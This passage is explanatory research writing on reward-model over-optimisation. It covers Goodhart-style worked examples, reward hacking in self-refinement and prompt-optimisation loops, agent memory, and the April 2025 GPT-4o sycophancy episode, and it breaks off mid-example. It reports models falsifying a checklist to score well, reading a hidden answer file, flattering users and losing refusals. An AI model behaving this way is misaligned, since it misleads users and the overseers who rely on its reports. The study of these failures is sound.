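The two coefficients can be understood through Goodhart's law. Regressional error, the noise that makes a winning answer look better than it is, affects the straight part of the curve. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this error to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

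If quality and error are normally distributed, as assumed earlier, and each has a variance of 1, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 1,000 scores about 4.6 points above average. About 2.3 of those points come from quality and the other 2.3 from error.

The same assumptions explain why $d$ is a convenient scale. The highest of $n$ normal draws lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for $n = 10$ and about 3.9 for $n = 10{,}000$. Dividing each figure by the $d$ of its best-of-n policy gives about 1.3 in both cases, so the proxy score rises almost linearly with $d$. True quality also rises linearly, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues therefore treat the difference between the proxy's slope and $\alpha$ as the amount of regressional error.

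Noise of this kind cannot bend the curve downwards, so $\beta$ needs another explanation. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of it to extremal error, which grows as the policy's answers move further from those in the reward model's training data. Wang and colleagues give the same account, in which a high score reflects real quality early in training but mostly surface features later. This is an interpretation of the fitted curves, as the original experiment did not sort the errors by type.

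### Five possible answers

Best-of-n picks only from the starting policy's own answers, but it can still select unfamiliar ones by making rare answers common. Wahi built an example that can be worked out exactly because the model can give only five answers to a question.

| Answer | Starting probability | True score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
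| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The proxy's scores are nearly right for a, b and c, which make up 96% of what the model writes. Its scores for d and e are far too high.

To find how often best-of-n returns each answer, list the answers from the lowest proxy score to the highest and let $F_i$ be the total starting probability of answer $i$ and everything below it. The winner is $i$ or lower only if all $n$ draws are, which has probability $F_i^n$. Subtracting the chance that the winner is lower than $i$ gives

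$$q_n(i) = F_i^{\,n} - F_{i-1}^{\,n}.$$

For answer c and $n = 8$, the probability is $0.96^8 - 0.80^8 \approx 0.721 - 0.168 \approx 0.55$. Weighting each answer's two scores by these probabilities gives the averages in the next table, which are calculated from Wahi's values.

| $n$ | Share of c | Share of d | Share of e | Average proxy score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.300 | 0.309 |
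| 8 | 55% | 24% | 4% | 0.776 | 0.680 |
| 64 | 7% | 65% | 27% | 0.933 | 0.354 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.7% | 99.3% | about 0.999 | about 0.102 |

Up to $n = 8$, selection mostly replaces answers a and b with c, and the true score more than doubles, reaching its peak. By $n = 64$, answers d and e have grown from 4% to 93% of the output, and most of the gain has disappeared. At $n = 1{,}000$, the system nearly always returns e and does much worse than with no selection.

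A developer who checked the proxy on ordinary outputs would have found little wrong with it, since the two averages at $n = 1$ differ by less than 0.01. The proxy score also rises at every step, so the developer could detect the fall in quality after $n = 8$ only by measuring the selected answers with an independent measure of quality.

### Why distance does not predict harm

Optimisation can make a policy worse even when it moves the policy only a short way from its starting point, so developers cannot rely on KL divergence alone to detect harm. Wahi scores the same five answers with a second proxy, which gives them 0.90, 0.50, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.10. Its worst error is on answer a, the worthless answer that the model already gives half the time. Best-of-2 raises the average proxy score from 0.75 to 0.85 but lowers the true score from 0.31 to 0.18, at a KL divergence of about 0.17 nats. Under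 the first proxy, best-of-8 moved the policy by about 1.1 nats and more than doubled its true score.

Distance does put a ceiling on how much worse the proxy's overestimate can become. Let $g(\pi) = \hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)$ be the average amount by which the proxy overrates a policy, and suppose that the errors on single outputs all lie within a range of width $M$. Then

$$|g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)| \le M\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_0)}{2}}.$$

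Optimisation can change a policy's average error only by moving probability from some outputs to others, and the change is at most $M$ times the amount of probability moved. Pinsker's inequality limits that amount to $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$.

The bound is often too loose to be useful. If the errors lie within a range of width $M$, their average cannot change by more than $M$, but the bound exceeds $M$ once the divergence passes 2 nats, which can happen with best-of-20. Below 2 nats, the bound limits how much the overestimate can change but does not show whether it rises or falls.

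Whether a change to the policy does harm depends on where the proxy's mistakes are, which the KL divergence does not measure. Wahi shows this with three worthless outputs. The starting policy gives each a third of the time, and the proxy wrongly gives the second a score of 1, so the average overestimate is 0.33. A new policy with probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 is 0.280 nats from the start, but its overestimate falls to 0.15 because it gives the second output less often. Another policy, with probabilities of about 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, is only 0.013 nats from the start, yet its overestimate rises to 0.40.

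Comparing optimisation methods by KL divergence is also problematic. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same deterioration. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the last one, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The same threshold, such as 10 nats, would therefore represent different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

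### Penalties and heavy tails

A penalty on KL divergence has a more serious weakness if the scorer occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an answer and $X$ is the error. They call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Extreme values are then rare, but much more common than under a normal distribution.

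Their construction starts with the original policy and raises the probability of answers that score above some high threshold $t$ until they make up a share $1/t$ of the output. One answer in $t$ now scores more than $t$, so the average score rises by about a point or more. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{1}{t} \log \frac{1/t}{P(U > t)}.$$

The next table works out the full divergence for two invented tails. The first is heavy and the second, an exponential, is light.

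| Probability of scoring above $t$ | $t = 10$ | $t = 100$ | $t = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t^{-3}$ | 0.37 nats | 0.08 nats | 0.01 nats |
| $e^{-t}$ | 0.68 nats | 0.94 nats | 0.99 nats |

An extra point of average score always adds close to one nat of KL divergence with the light tail, but almost none with the heavy tail. At $t = 1{,}000$, the policy behaves exactly as before in 999 answers out of 1,000, so its average quality and the penalty hardly change. Using a share of $c/t$ instead of $1/t$ raises the average score by at least about $c$ points, for any $c$, and the divergence still shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome, an arbitrarily high score with no gain in value, catastrophic Goodhart.

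Such policies exist whenever the score is heavy-tailed, but training may not find them. It could instead raise the score and the divergence together, and true value might rise too. The theorem shows only that, when large errors are common enough, a small KL divergence does not guarantee that a higher score means higher true value.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true value rises without limit as the penalty is relaxed, provided that value itself has no upper limit. Without independence, this can fail even if the errors average zero at every level of quality. For example, a scorer might be accurate about very good and very bad answers but noisy about middling ones. The very highest scores then come almost entirely from middling answers that the scorer happened to overrate, so demanding a higher score eventually stops producing better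 answers.

The researchers tested which case applies in practice on two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 answers written by a chat model looked light-tailed, but some results for random strings of text were less clear. They also searched for strings that the larger model would score unusually highly. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by more than 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points, a poor trade-off for an optimiser. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it cannot rule out rarer and larger errors.

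However, light-tailed, independent errors should not produce the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that the errors are not independent, because answers that a reward model overrates tend to have features that people dislike. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might instead have had heavier tails than the public ones. They argue that, in either case, the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

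Capping the score prevents unlimited rewards but can introduce another problem. For example, an agent that trades shares has heavy-tailed real profits and losses. Capping its reward removes its incentive to prefer a bad day to a ruinous one.

### Training without a reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. In *direct alignment* methods, the best known of which is direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train the policy on the human comparisons themselves. The idea comes from the RLHF objective. For any reward, that objective has a known best policy, so one can work backwards from a policy to the reward for which it would be best. Up to a term that is the same for all answers to a prompt, that reward is

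$$r(x,y) = \beta_{\mathrm{KL}} \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\beta_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the price of straying. DPO adjusts the policy until this implied reward predicts people's choices.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that over-optimisation occurs even without a separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three direct alignment methods and seven strengths of penalty for diverging from the starting model. They then used GPT-4 to judge how often the results were better than human-written summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew. With weak penalties, most runs performed best a quarter of the way through their first pass over the training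 data, then got worse.

The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost at once. The largest model was less prone to it, and under IPO, one of the three methods, it showed little or no decline. This is consistent with the weak effect of policy size in the earlier experiment, where the reward model stayed the same while the policy grew. In a direct method, one network serves as both, so a larger policy also brings a larger implied reward model.

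The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the new win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the best-of-n formula with a constant added, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate over this range, but they are not enough to determine the curve's exact form.

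Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the training objective constrains the model. The objective rewards a gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers in each pair, and this gap can widen even as both probabilities fall. The lost probability has to go to other texts, about which the comparisons contain no direct information.

They also found no warning sign in the training statistics. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implied reward on human comparisons had no clear relation to the quality of the summaries. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation, so padding cannot have been the only shortcut.

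### Curves of other shapes

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four patterns in how true quality changes under methods such as best-of-n. It can rise and then fall, or it can improve throughout, as it does when the proxy adds the same bonus to every answer. It can also decline from the start, as under Wahi's second proxy, or fall first and recover later, which they call reward grokking.

As an example of the last pattern, suppose half of a model's answers are fair and worth 0.5, 45% are worthless but score higher, and 5% are excellent, worth 1, and score highest. Average quality is 0.30 with no selection, about 0.21 when the top-scoring of $n = 3$ answers is selected, and about 0.64 at $n = 20$. A developer who tested the scorer only on small batches would reject it, even though it works well on large ones.

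Khalaf and colleagues link the pattern to how true quality changes at the bottom and the top of the proxy's ranking. The top matters most for large $n$, since nearly all the returned answers come from there. According to their main theorem, the curve turns at most once for any bounded measure of true quality, but this appears to be too strong. If it held, a developer who had passed one peak could stop looking for another.

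Suppose that the bottom 90% of answers in the proxy's ranking are worthless, the next 9.9% are good, the next 0.099% are worthless and the top 0.001% are good. If a good answer is worth 1 and the proxy picks its top-ranked answer from $n$ samples, average quality is about 0.10 with no selection, 0.93 at $n = 30$, 0.06 at $n = 5{,}000$ and 0.99 at $n = 500{,}000$. Average quality therefore rises, falls and rises again as $n$ grows. It changes direction at most once if true quality changes direction no more than once from the bottom of the ranking to the top, which is plausible for many scorers but needs checking.

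In their main experiment, Khalaf and colleagues trained proxy models with 44 million parameters on labels from a larger reward model, and in some runs they deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong. Several of these proxies produced the familiar rise and fall in the larger model's score as selection became stronger. When a proxy's scores conflict with the larger model's throughout, it is best not to select at all.

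### Newer measurements

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) is the most direct successor to the 2022 study. Its gold model has 70 billion parameters, and its proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. The earlier formulas came from curve-fitting, whereas this paper derives an upper limit on performance from information theory and proves that a policy can reach it. The resulting law accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in the paper's measurements, both for best-of-n and for a method that reweights the policy's answers by their scores. It also holds when the size of the models and the noise in the comparisons vary. In the newer work, performance can level off instead of falling.

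Many reward models now write out a verdict, sometimes after reasoning, whereas older ones produced only a number. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tests these newer models by using their preferences to train policies and then ranking the policies in head-to-head comparisons. Given what Rafailov's team found about accuracy, this is a better test than counting how often a reward model agrees with a fixed set of labels.

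The older coefficients come from GPT-3 policies and proxies of at most 3 billion parameters, and even the 2026 proxies are small, so the older coefficients should not be applied to the systems that companies deploy today. The qualitative finding that a proxy can keep rising after quality has peaked is the most likely to generalise, because it has recurred with different models, methods and judges.

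### What a stand-in for people cannot show

All of these experiments measure quality with another model. This makes thousands of measurements affordable, but it hides any error that the judge shares with the proxy. Let $H$ be what people would actually think of an answer, $S$ an error that both reward models make, and $Z$ an error that only the proxy makes:

$$\text{gold} = H + S, \qquad \text{proxy} = H + S + Z.$$

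The experiment can detect only $Z$. If the three parts are independent and normal with equal variances, a 3-point rise in the proxy brings a 2-point rise in the gold score but only a 1-point rise in $H$, so the gold curve would show twice the real benefit. Shared errors are likely when two reward models have the same architecture and one was trained on the other's labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models might keep their results from carrying over to real settings.

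They also note that their design leaves out a second kind of over-optimisation, which comes from the gap between the labels people give and what those people want. In a well-known case, researchers used human feedback to train a robotic hand to grasp a ball, but the hand only appeared to grasp it. A gold model trained on the same feedback would have scored this as a success.

The synthetic judge is also more consistent than people. It always preferred the answer with the higher gold score, however small the difference, whereas human raters disagree with one another and with themselves. Adding random wrong labels, as Khalaf's team did, imitates some of this inconsistency, but people's mistakes are often systematic. If most raters favour a confident tone, collecting more of their ratings will not average out that preference.

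For real users, the true peak may come earlier than the gold curve suggests, and the fitted formulas cannot show how much earlier. The riddle is a small hint of this problem. Its usual answer, a sponge, scored 0.48, but the pothole scored 0.55, so it counted as an improvement.

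## Loops that rewrite text while the model stays fixed

A score can affect a model's answers through the prompt, as well as through training, which changes the model's weights, or best-of-n selection, which discards lower-scoring answers. The model writes an answer, a judge scores and comments on it, and the program running the loop adds the answer, score and comments to the prompt before the model tries again. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) survey how models can improve themselves without continuous human supervision in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*. They count this kind of refinement, which leaves the weights unchanged, as one of four stages in the process.

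### How a prompt carries the score forward

Let $x$ be the task and $c_t$ the text that has built up in the prompt by round $t$. The model writes an answer $y_t$, the judge returns a score $s_t$ and comments $f_t$, and the program adds all three to the prompt:

$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, c_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = c_t + (y_t, s_t, f_t).$$

The function $\pi$ never changes, but the text around the task does, so the probabilities of the possible answers change as they would after training. A model that has learned from many examples of how people revise their work will probably add vivid detail when asked for more, whether or not the text needed any. If following the comments produces more of what the judge rewards, the score rises. Researchers use the term *in-context reward hacking* for reward hacking that arises from feedback in the prompt, with no change to the weights.

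A bad revision does more damage if the text is still used after the conversation ends. A program that refines a single answer normally discards the history, but a developer may reuse revised instructions in a shared prompt, and an agent may store notes on past jobs and read them before starting similar ones.

### Twenty-three essays and five rounds of editing

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, measured what happens when a model refines one text at a time. They started with 23 personal essays written by people for college applications. One language model acted as both judge and author, with different instructions for each role. The judge gave the essay a mark from 1 to 10 for each of conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, then gave an overall mark and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay.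 Both roles had the same rubric, and neither prompt revealed that the other party was a language model.

After five rounds, each essay had six versions, including the original. The researchers ran the loop with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4, and let each role see either one or three earlier rounds. This gave four combinations and 92 series of essays for each model.

To find out whether the essays had really improved, they hired 23 human annotators, all native English speakers with a background in the humanities, and first tested them on essays of known quality. Three annotators marked each essay using the model's rubric. No annotator saw two versions from the same series, so nobody could reward an essay just for having changed. The same model also marked each version as a second, *offline* judge, with no access to the history and no influence on the edits.

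With GPT-3.5, the judge inside the loop and the human annotators gave the original essays similar marks, but the judge marked the edited versions much higher than the humans did. In the last round, the human marks fell while the judge's stayed level. The offline judge's marks remained close to the human ones, so something about taking part in the loop raised the inside judge's marks, and using a language model as judge doesn't explain the gap by itself.

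The effect was weaker with GPT-4. The GPT-4 judge also overrated the edited essays, especially in the middle rounds, but the human marks rose towards the end instead of falling.

Pan and colleagues count any significant divergence between the judge's scores and the humans' scores as reward hacking. This definition is broader than usual because it includes inflated scores for essays that did improve. Human ratings of quality fell only in the GPT-3.5 results.

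One published series of essay drafts, about a student who led a choral speaking team, shows a single round of the loop. The original ended on a joke, in which the student mentioned as an afterthought that the team had finished in the top three. In the second round, the judge recommended deeper reflection on the wider implications of the experience. The author changed heavy rain to torrential rain and added two sentences about trust, motivation and collaboration after the joke, so the essay now ended on a moral. The judge raised its mark for depth from 7 to 9.

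In the next round the author returned the text unchanged, but the judge lowered its mark for depth to 8 and its mark for details from 9 to 7. Single marks are therefore noisy, and the evidence for a divergence comes from the averages.

With GPT-3.5, conventions was the only rubric item on which the human marks and the judge's marks both kept rising. On the others, the human marks levelled off after one round or fell in the last few. This may be because grammar and punctuation follow fairly settled rules, so a judge is less likely to mistake a change for an improvement than it is with style or depth.

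### Shared history and shared blind spots

The gap between the judge and the humans depended on how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see. It was clear when both saw one round and larger when both saw three, but it was not statistically significant when one saw one round and the other saw three. The length of the history alone cannot explain this, since the mixed settings contain more text than the setting with one round each. However, there were only 23 series in each combination, so a real but smaller gap could easily have gone undetected in the mixed settings.

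Pan and colleagues suggest that because the author and the judge are the same model, they associate the same features of a text with quality and misread the rubric in the same way. The author's edits then drift towards essays that both roles overrate. As the shared dialogue grows, the opening instructions that tell the two roles apart also make up a smaller part of each prompt.

The offline judge is hard to explain on this account because it was the same model. If the blind spots lay in the weights alone, it should have overrated the essays too, so the shared history must have brought them out somehow. A simpler possibility is that the judge in the loop scored essays higher for responding to its earlier criticism. But when the judge was given three rounds of history and the author one, the judge still had that criticism in its context, and the gap was not significant. The experiment doesn't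 settle the matter, partly because it never paired an author with a judge from a different model.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) examines a different kind of loop, in which a model trains against a judge. Judges with no reference answer end up measuring whether an answer looks plausible. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before reading the candidate's, the rate at which it accepted wrong answers fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. This supports the idea that what a judge reads before deciding can cause the mistake. The remedy works for questions with a definite answer, but not for a personal essay, which has no correct version for the judge to work out in advance.

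### Tweets that attract attention

Pan and colleagues also describe a concurrent experiment by another team, led by Alexander Pan, in which a model repeatedly refined tweets to increase engagement. In this test, which used simulated people, the tweets became more toxic. The score did not include toxicity, whereas the essay judge inaccurately scored the quality it was supposed to measure.

In a separate test of such a loop with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, *LCO* (2026) found that toxicity rose in 50% to 80% of runs without safeguards. Toxicity would rise in about half of runs if it drifted at random, so only the upper part of that range is clear evidence of a problem. These models are also old, so the result is weak evidence of how a current model would write tweets.

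### Reflecting until the score improves

Loops can also lead a model to strategies it would almost never use on a first attempt. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave four OpenAI models a task in which a busy user wants to know whether every item on a checklist for an expensive experiment has been done. Some of the unfinished items were the model's own responsibility, and it was too late to do them. The model scored 1 if it made the checklist look complete and −1 if it did not. After a low score, the program showed the model the score, told it to reflect on how to do better, and let it try again in the same conversation.

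GPT-4o-mini never falsified the checklist in 10,000 separate first attempts, but it did so in 2% of conversations with repeated reflection. Extra attempts alone do not explain the increase. The true first-attempt rate is probably below 0.03%, so even ten independent attempts would produce a falsified checklist less than 0.3% of the time. GPT-4o falsified the checklist in 0.2% of first attempts. With reflection, the rate among the stronger models reached up to 97%, and these models tended to do it in fewer rounds.

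The models could not succeed honestly, because a truthful report always scored −1 and the program kept prompting them to improve until the score passed a threshold. Most real tasks can be done honestly and still score well, so 97% is not an estimate of how often a deployed model would cheat. The experiment does show that testing only first attempts can miss behaviour that appears once a model sees its score and tries again. In a harder task, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could score well only by changing the code that calculated their reward, and reflection without training did not lead either model to do so.

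### Prompts that outlive the conversation

In persistent prompt optimisation, the loop produces a set of instructions for later use. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes running such loops for several months on contract analysis, legal compliance and code review, using models released in 2026. One model diagnoses the failures, another proposes a small edit $p$ to the current prompt $S$, and a third reviews it. The system then tries the new prompt on the training cases and keeps the edit only if the pass rate $R$ has not fallen:

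$$R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S).$$

This rule protects the pass rate, but it can protect performance on the task only as far as the pass rate reflects it. In the case already mentioned, the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0% with no gain in precision. An LLM judge compared each explanation with one that a human reviewer had written, and it gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. Nothing in the record of edits had indicated that the judge preferred them, but copying them was easier than finding defects more accurately.

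This is one author's account of one production case. Wahi used small sets of 9 to 100 cases, and each pass rate comes from a single run. None of the listed sets has a size that could produce both 23.1% (which fits 3 of 13 cases) and 80.0% (which fits 12 of 15), so the judge may have marked different cases before and after the edit. The rise is too large to dismiss as noise from a handful of cases, but its exact size is unreliable.

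Two other incidents show that the judge's preferences are not always at fault. In one, an early prototype used an optimiser to revise the instructions of a model that rated code from 1 to 5, aiming to bring its ratings closer to those of human experts. The optimiser replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The rating model then produced text that the scoring program could not read, and the program recorded a 3 for everything without reporting an error. A constant 3 was closer to the experts' ratings than the model's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system promoted the placeholder prompt. A person noticed the problem during an audit.

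In the other incident, a fault in the data pipeline had labelled a contract without its mandatory tax clauses as compliant. The agent correctly flagged the omission, the judge marked this as an error, and the optimiser removed the tax rules from the prompt. The bad label would have produced only one wrong mark if used once, but in the loop it caused the system to stop checking for a real defect.

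Prompt optimisation can also work. Wahi optimised a prompt on 81 of the 100 contracts in the largest set and held out the other 19. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the training contracts and 10.5 on the held-out ones, so the gain is unlikely to be mere overfitting. But an LLM judge marked both groups, so the comparison could not detect a shortcut that raised the judge's scores on both without improving the output.

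### How far a prompt can reach

A prompt has less direct control over a model than training does, and that sometimes limits the damage. Wahi illustrates this with the same five answers, a to e, that showed how best-of-n goes wrong. Each answer gets a number $f_i$, which is −1, 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 in turn, and a prompt can shift the starting probabilities only as follows:

$$\pi_t(i) \propto \pi_0(i)\, e^{t f_i}, \qquad |t| \le 2.$$

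A positive $t$ favours the later answers, and a negative $t$ favours the earlier ones. If the proxy overrates the rare answers d and e, the highest-scoring prompt has $t = 2$. It raises the average proxy score to 0.79 and the true score from 0.31 to 0.60. Unlike best-of-n, the prompt can't concentrate on the rare answer e alone.

But if the proxy overrates the common, worthless answer a, the highest-scoring prompt has $t = -2$. The proxy score rises to 0.87 and the true score drops to 0.04. Limiting how far a prompt can shift the model's answers does not prevent this error, because the overrated answer is already common. Real prompts may not follow this formula, and limiting the number of edits does not limit how much the model's behaviour changes.

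### Fitting a prompt to its judge

If an optimiser learns a particular judge's preferences, its prompts should do less well under other judges. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) found that the judge's disposition shaped the optimised prompts in legal question answering. Prompts optimised for a lenient judge transferred better to a strict judge than the other way round, and sometimes beat prompts optimised for the strict judge itself. This may be because a strict judge's demands are more particular to it, so prompts that satisfy them transfer less well.

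*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) reports a more reassuring result. Its optimiser, PDO, beat a rival called SPO when judged by Llama 3.3, the model that had also guided the search. The researchers then had judges from other model families re-mark the stored outputs of ten prompts from each method against reference answers. PDO kept its lead under every judge, so the lead was probably not just a product of Llama's preferences. The comparison cannot show whether fitting those preferences had inflated both methods' scores, because equal inflation would not change the difference between them.

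Prompts can also overfit the cases used to tune them. Wahi tuned the code-rating prompt on 15 directories, and its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings for 80% of them. On the full set of 54 directories, only 51.9% matched.

### Notes that an agent keeps

An agent's memory can become a persistent prompt that nobody set out to optimise. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained a history of past actions and their feedback, followed by a new request for which the action with the best feedback would harm the user or the business. In one medical case, the new patient had been shot, and the history showed good feedback for offering reassurance and suggesting deep breathing. Gemini-2.5-Pro gave the same advice to the new patient.

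Leading models followed the highly rated shortcut in more than 60% of cases. The researchers wrote most of these histories by hand to make the shortcut tempting, so the figure does not measure how often such notes arise in ordinary use. They reported similar results when they simulated the earlier conversations instead.

Memory can also weaken behaviour that the score doesn't measure. Shao and colleagues let an agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a large open model, complete three rounds of software-repair tasks and write down strategies that had worked. The score that shaped these notes counted only successful repairs. They then gave the agent the notes while testing it on harmful coding requests. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. It is less clear whether the content of the advice caused the fall or the mere presence of a long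 block of practical instructions made refusal less likely.

More recent models can also discover a shortcut on their own and reuse it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with a full memory of earlier games and access to a file system where the answer was hidden in a file. Opening that file counted as a hack, which the program could detect without a judge. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games before they first opened the file. After that, they almost always opened it again. Their memory now contained the answer's location, which made the shortcut much easier to repeat. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 never opened the file in this setting.

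### Whether stronger models do better

The early results conflict on whether stronger models make the problem worse. In the essay loop, GPT-4's marks diverged from human graders' less than GPT-3.5's did, but in the checklist task the stronger models cheated more. The difference probably comes from what greater capability could improve in each task. In the essay loop, a stronger model was both a better judge and a better editor, and either would narrow the gap between its marks and the humans'. In the checklist task, a fixed program gave the score and only falsification earned a high one, so greater capability mainly helped the model discover how to cheat.

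Newer tests do not show a consistent trend either. In Shao and colleagues' memory cases, Gemini-2.5-Pro was the most susceptible of seven models despite its strong general abilities, while GPT-5 had the lowest rate of harmful responses. Roth and colleagues compared twelve models on 21 games, each played in runs of three with memory carried over between games. The table below shows four of the models.

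| Model | Runs with at least one hack | Games won without hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-Codex | 23.3% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 58.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.9% | 56.9% |

The last column is the win rate in games where the model did not hack, a rough measure of skill. Models with nearly the same skill differed in their hack rates by a factor of almost three. A model's rate for one type of hack also did not predict its rate for another. How a developer trains a model may affect its hack rate more than its capability does, but the table is not enough to separate the two effects.

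In single games, an explicit ban on hacking lowered the hacking rate for every model that Roth and colleagues tested but did not bring it to zero. Most models hacked more often as the puzzles got harder. A stronger model may therefore need shortcuts less on the tasks people give it now, but just as much on the harder tasks they give it next.

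## Loops that run through users

Developers of a chat service can use its users' reactions to change the model. A thumbs-up can become a training example or part of a reward. A company can also use engagement counts, such as how often people return, to decide which version of a model to keep. In an *A/B test*, the company gives a new version to a small share of its users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. On a public leaderboard, people vote between answers from competing models, and developers then tune or select models to win votes.

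Loops that run through users are usually slower than those inside a prompt, because each cycle may end in a new release. The users who receive the answers also score them, so nobody has to build a substitute scorer and hope it matches their preferences. But users usually react to how an answer reads before they find out the results of using it.

### An immediate reaction and a lasting interest

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to book a flight, the booking fails, and the chatbot reports success. The user is pleased and presses thumbs-up. By the time they find out at the airport that they have no ticket, the rating may already be in the training data. The shopping assistant that Liang's team trained earned its high ratings in much the same way.

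Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, call users *gameable* if a model can get good ratings from them by harmful means. They give several reasons why real users might be gameable. People like to hear that they are right, rate an answer before its slower consequences appear, and cannot see everything the system did, such as a failed call to a booking tool. Some may also reward bad behaviour on purpose.

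Paid raters share some of users' weaknesses. But a model usually has no information about the particular rater who will score its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A user's messages contain clues about the person who will rate the reply, so training on users' ratings can teach a model to flatter one person and be frank with another.

Asking for a rating later solves part of the problem. A rating given after a month would reflect the missing ticket, but not harm that the user never traced to the chatbot or flattery that the user still enjoyed.

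### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more *sycophantic*: it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

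The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI explained GPT‑4o's sycophancy twice in the same week. In the first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

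According to the second explanation, when OpenAI builds an update, it trains the model by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once. These signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The relative weights of the signals shape what the model learns.

The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI had also seen memory of earlier conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

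OpenAI reached this diagnosis itself, within days, and published no weights or test results with it. It is also unclear how new the thumbs data was. Willison (2025), in a blog post that shares its title with OpenAI's, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI had collected this data for years and apparently never used it in training before. But OpenAI's first explanation described thumbs data as an ordinary part of how it shapes its models, so the April update may only have used it in a new way or given it more weight.

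### How one added signal changes the winner

A small invented example shows how a new signal can weaken an old one without anyone touching the old one. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model could give either of two replies. The honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings. The flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings carry a weight of $w$ and the main signal carries the rest, the totals are

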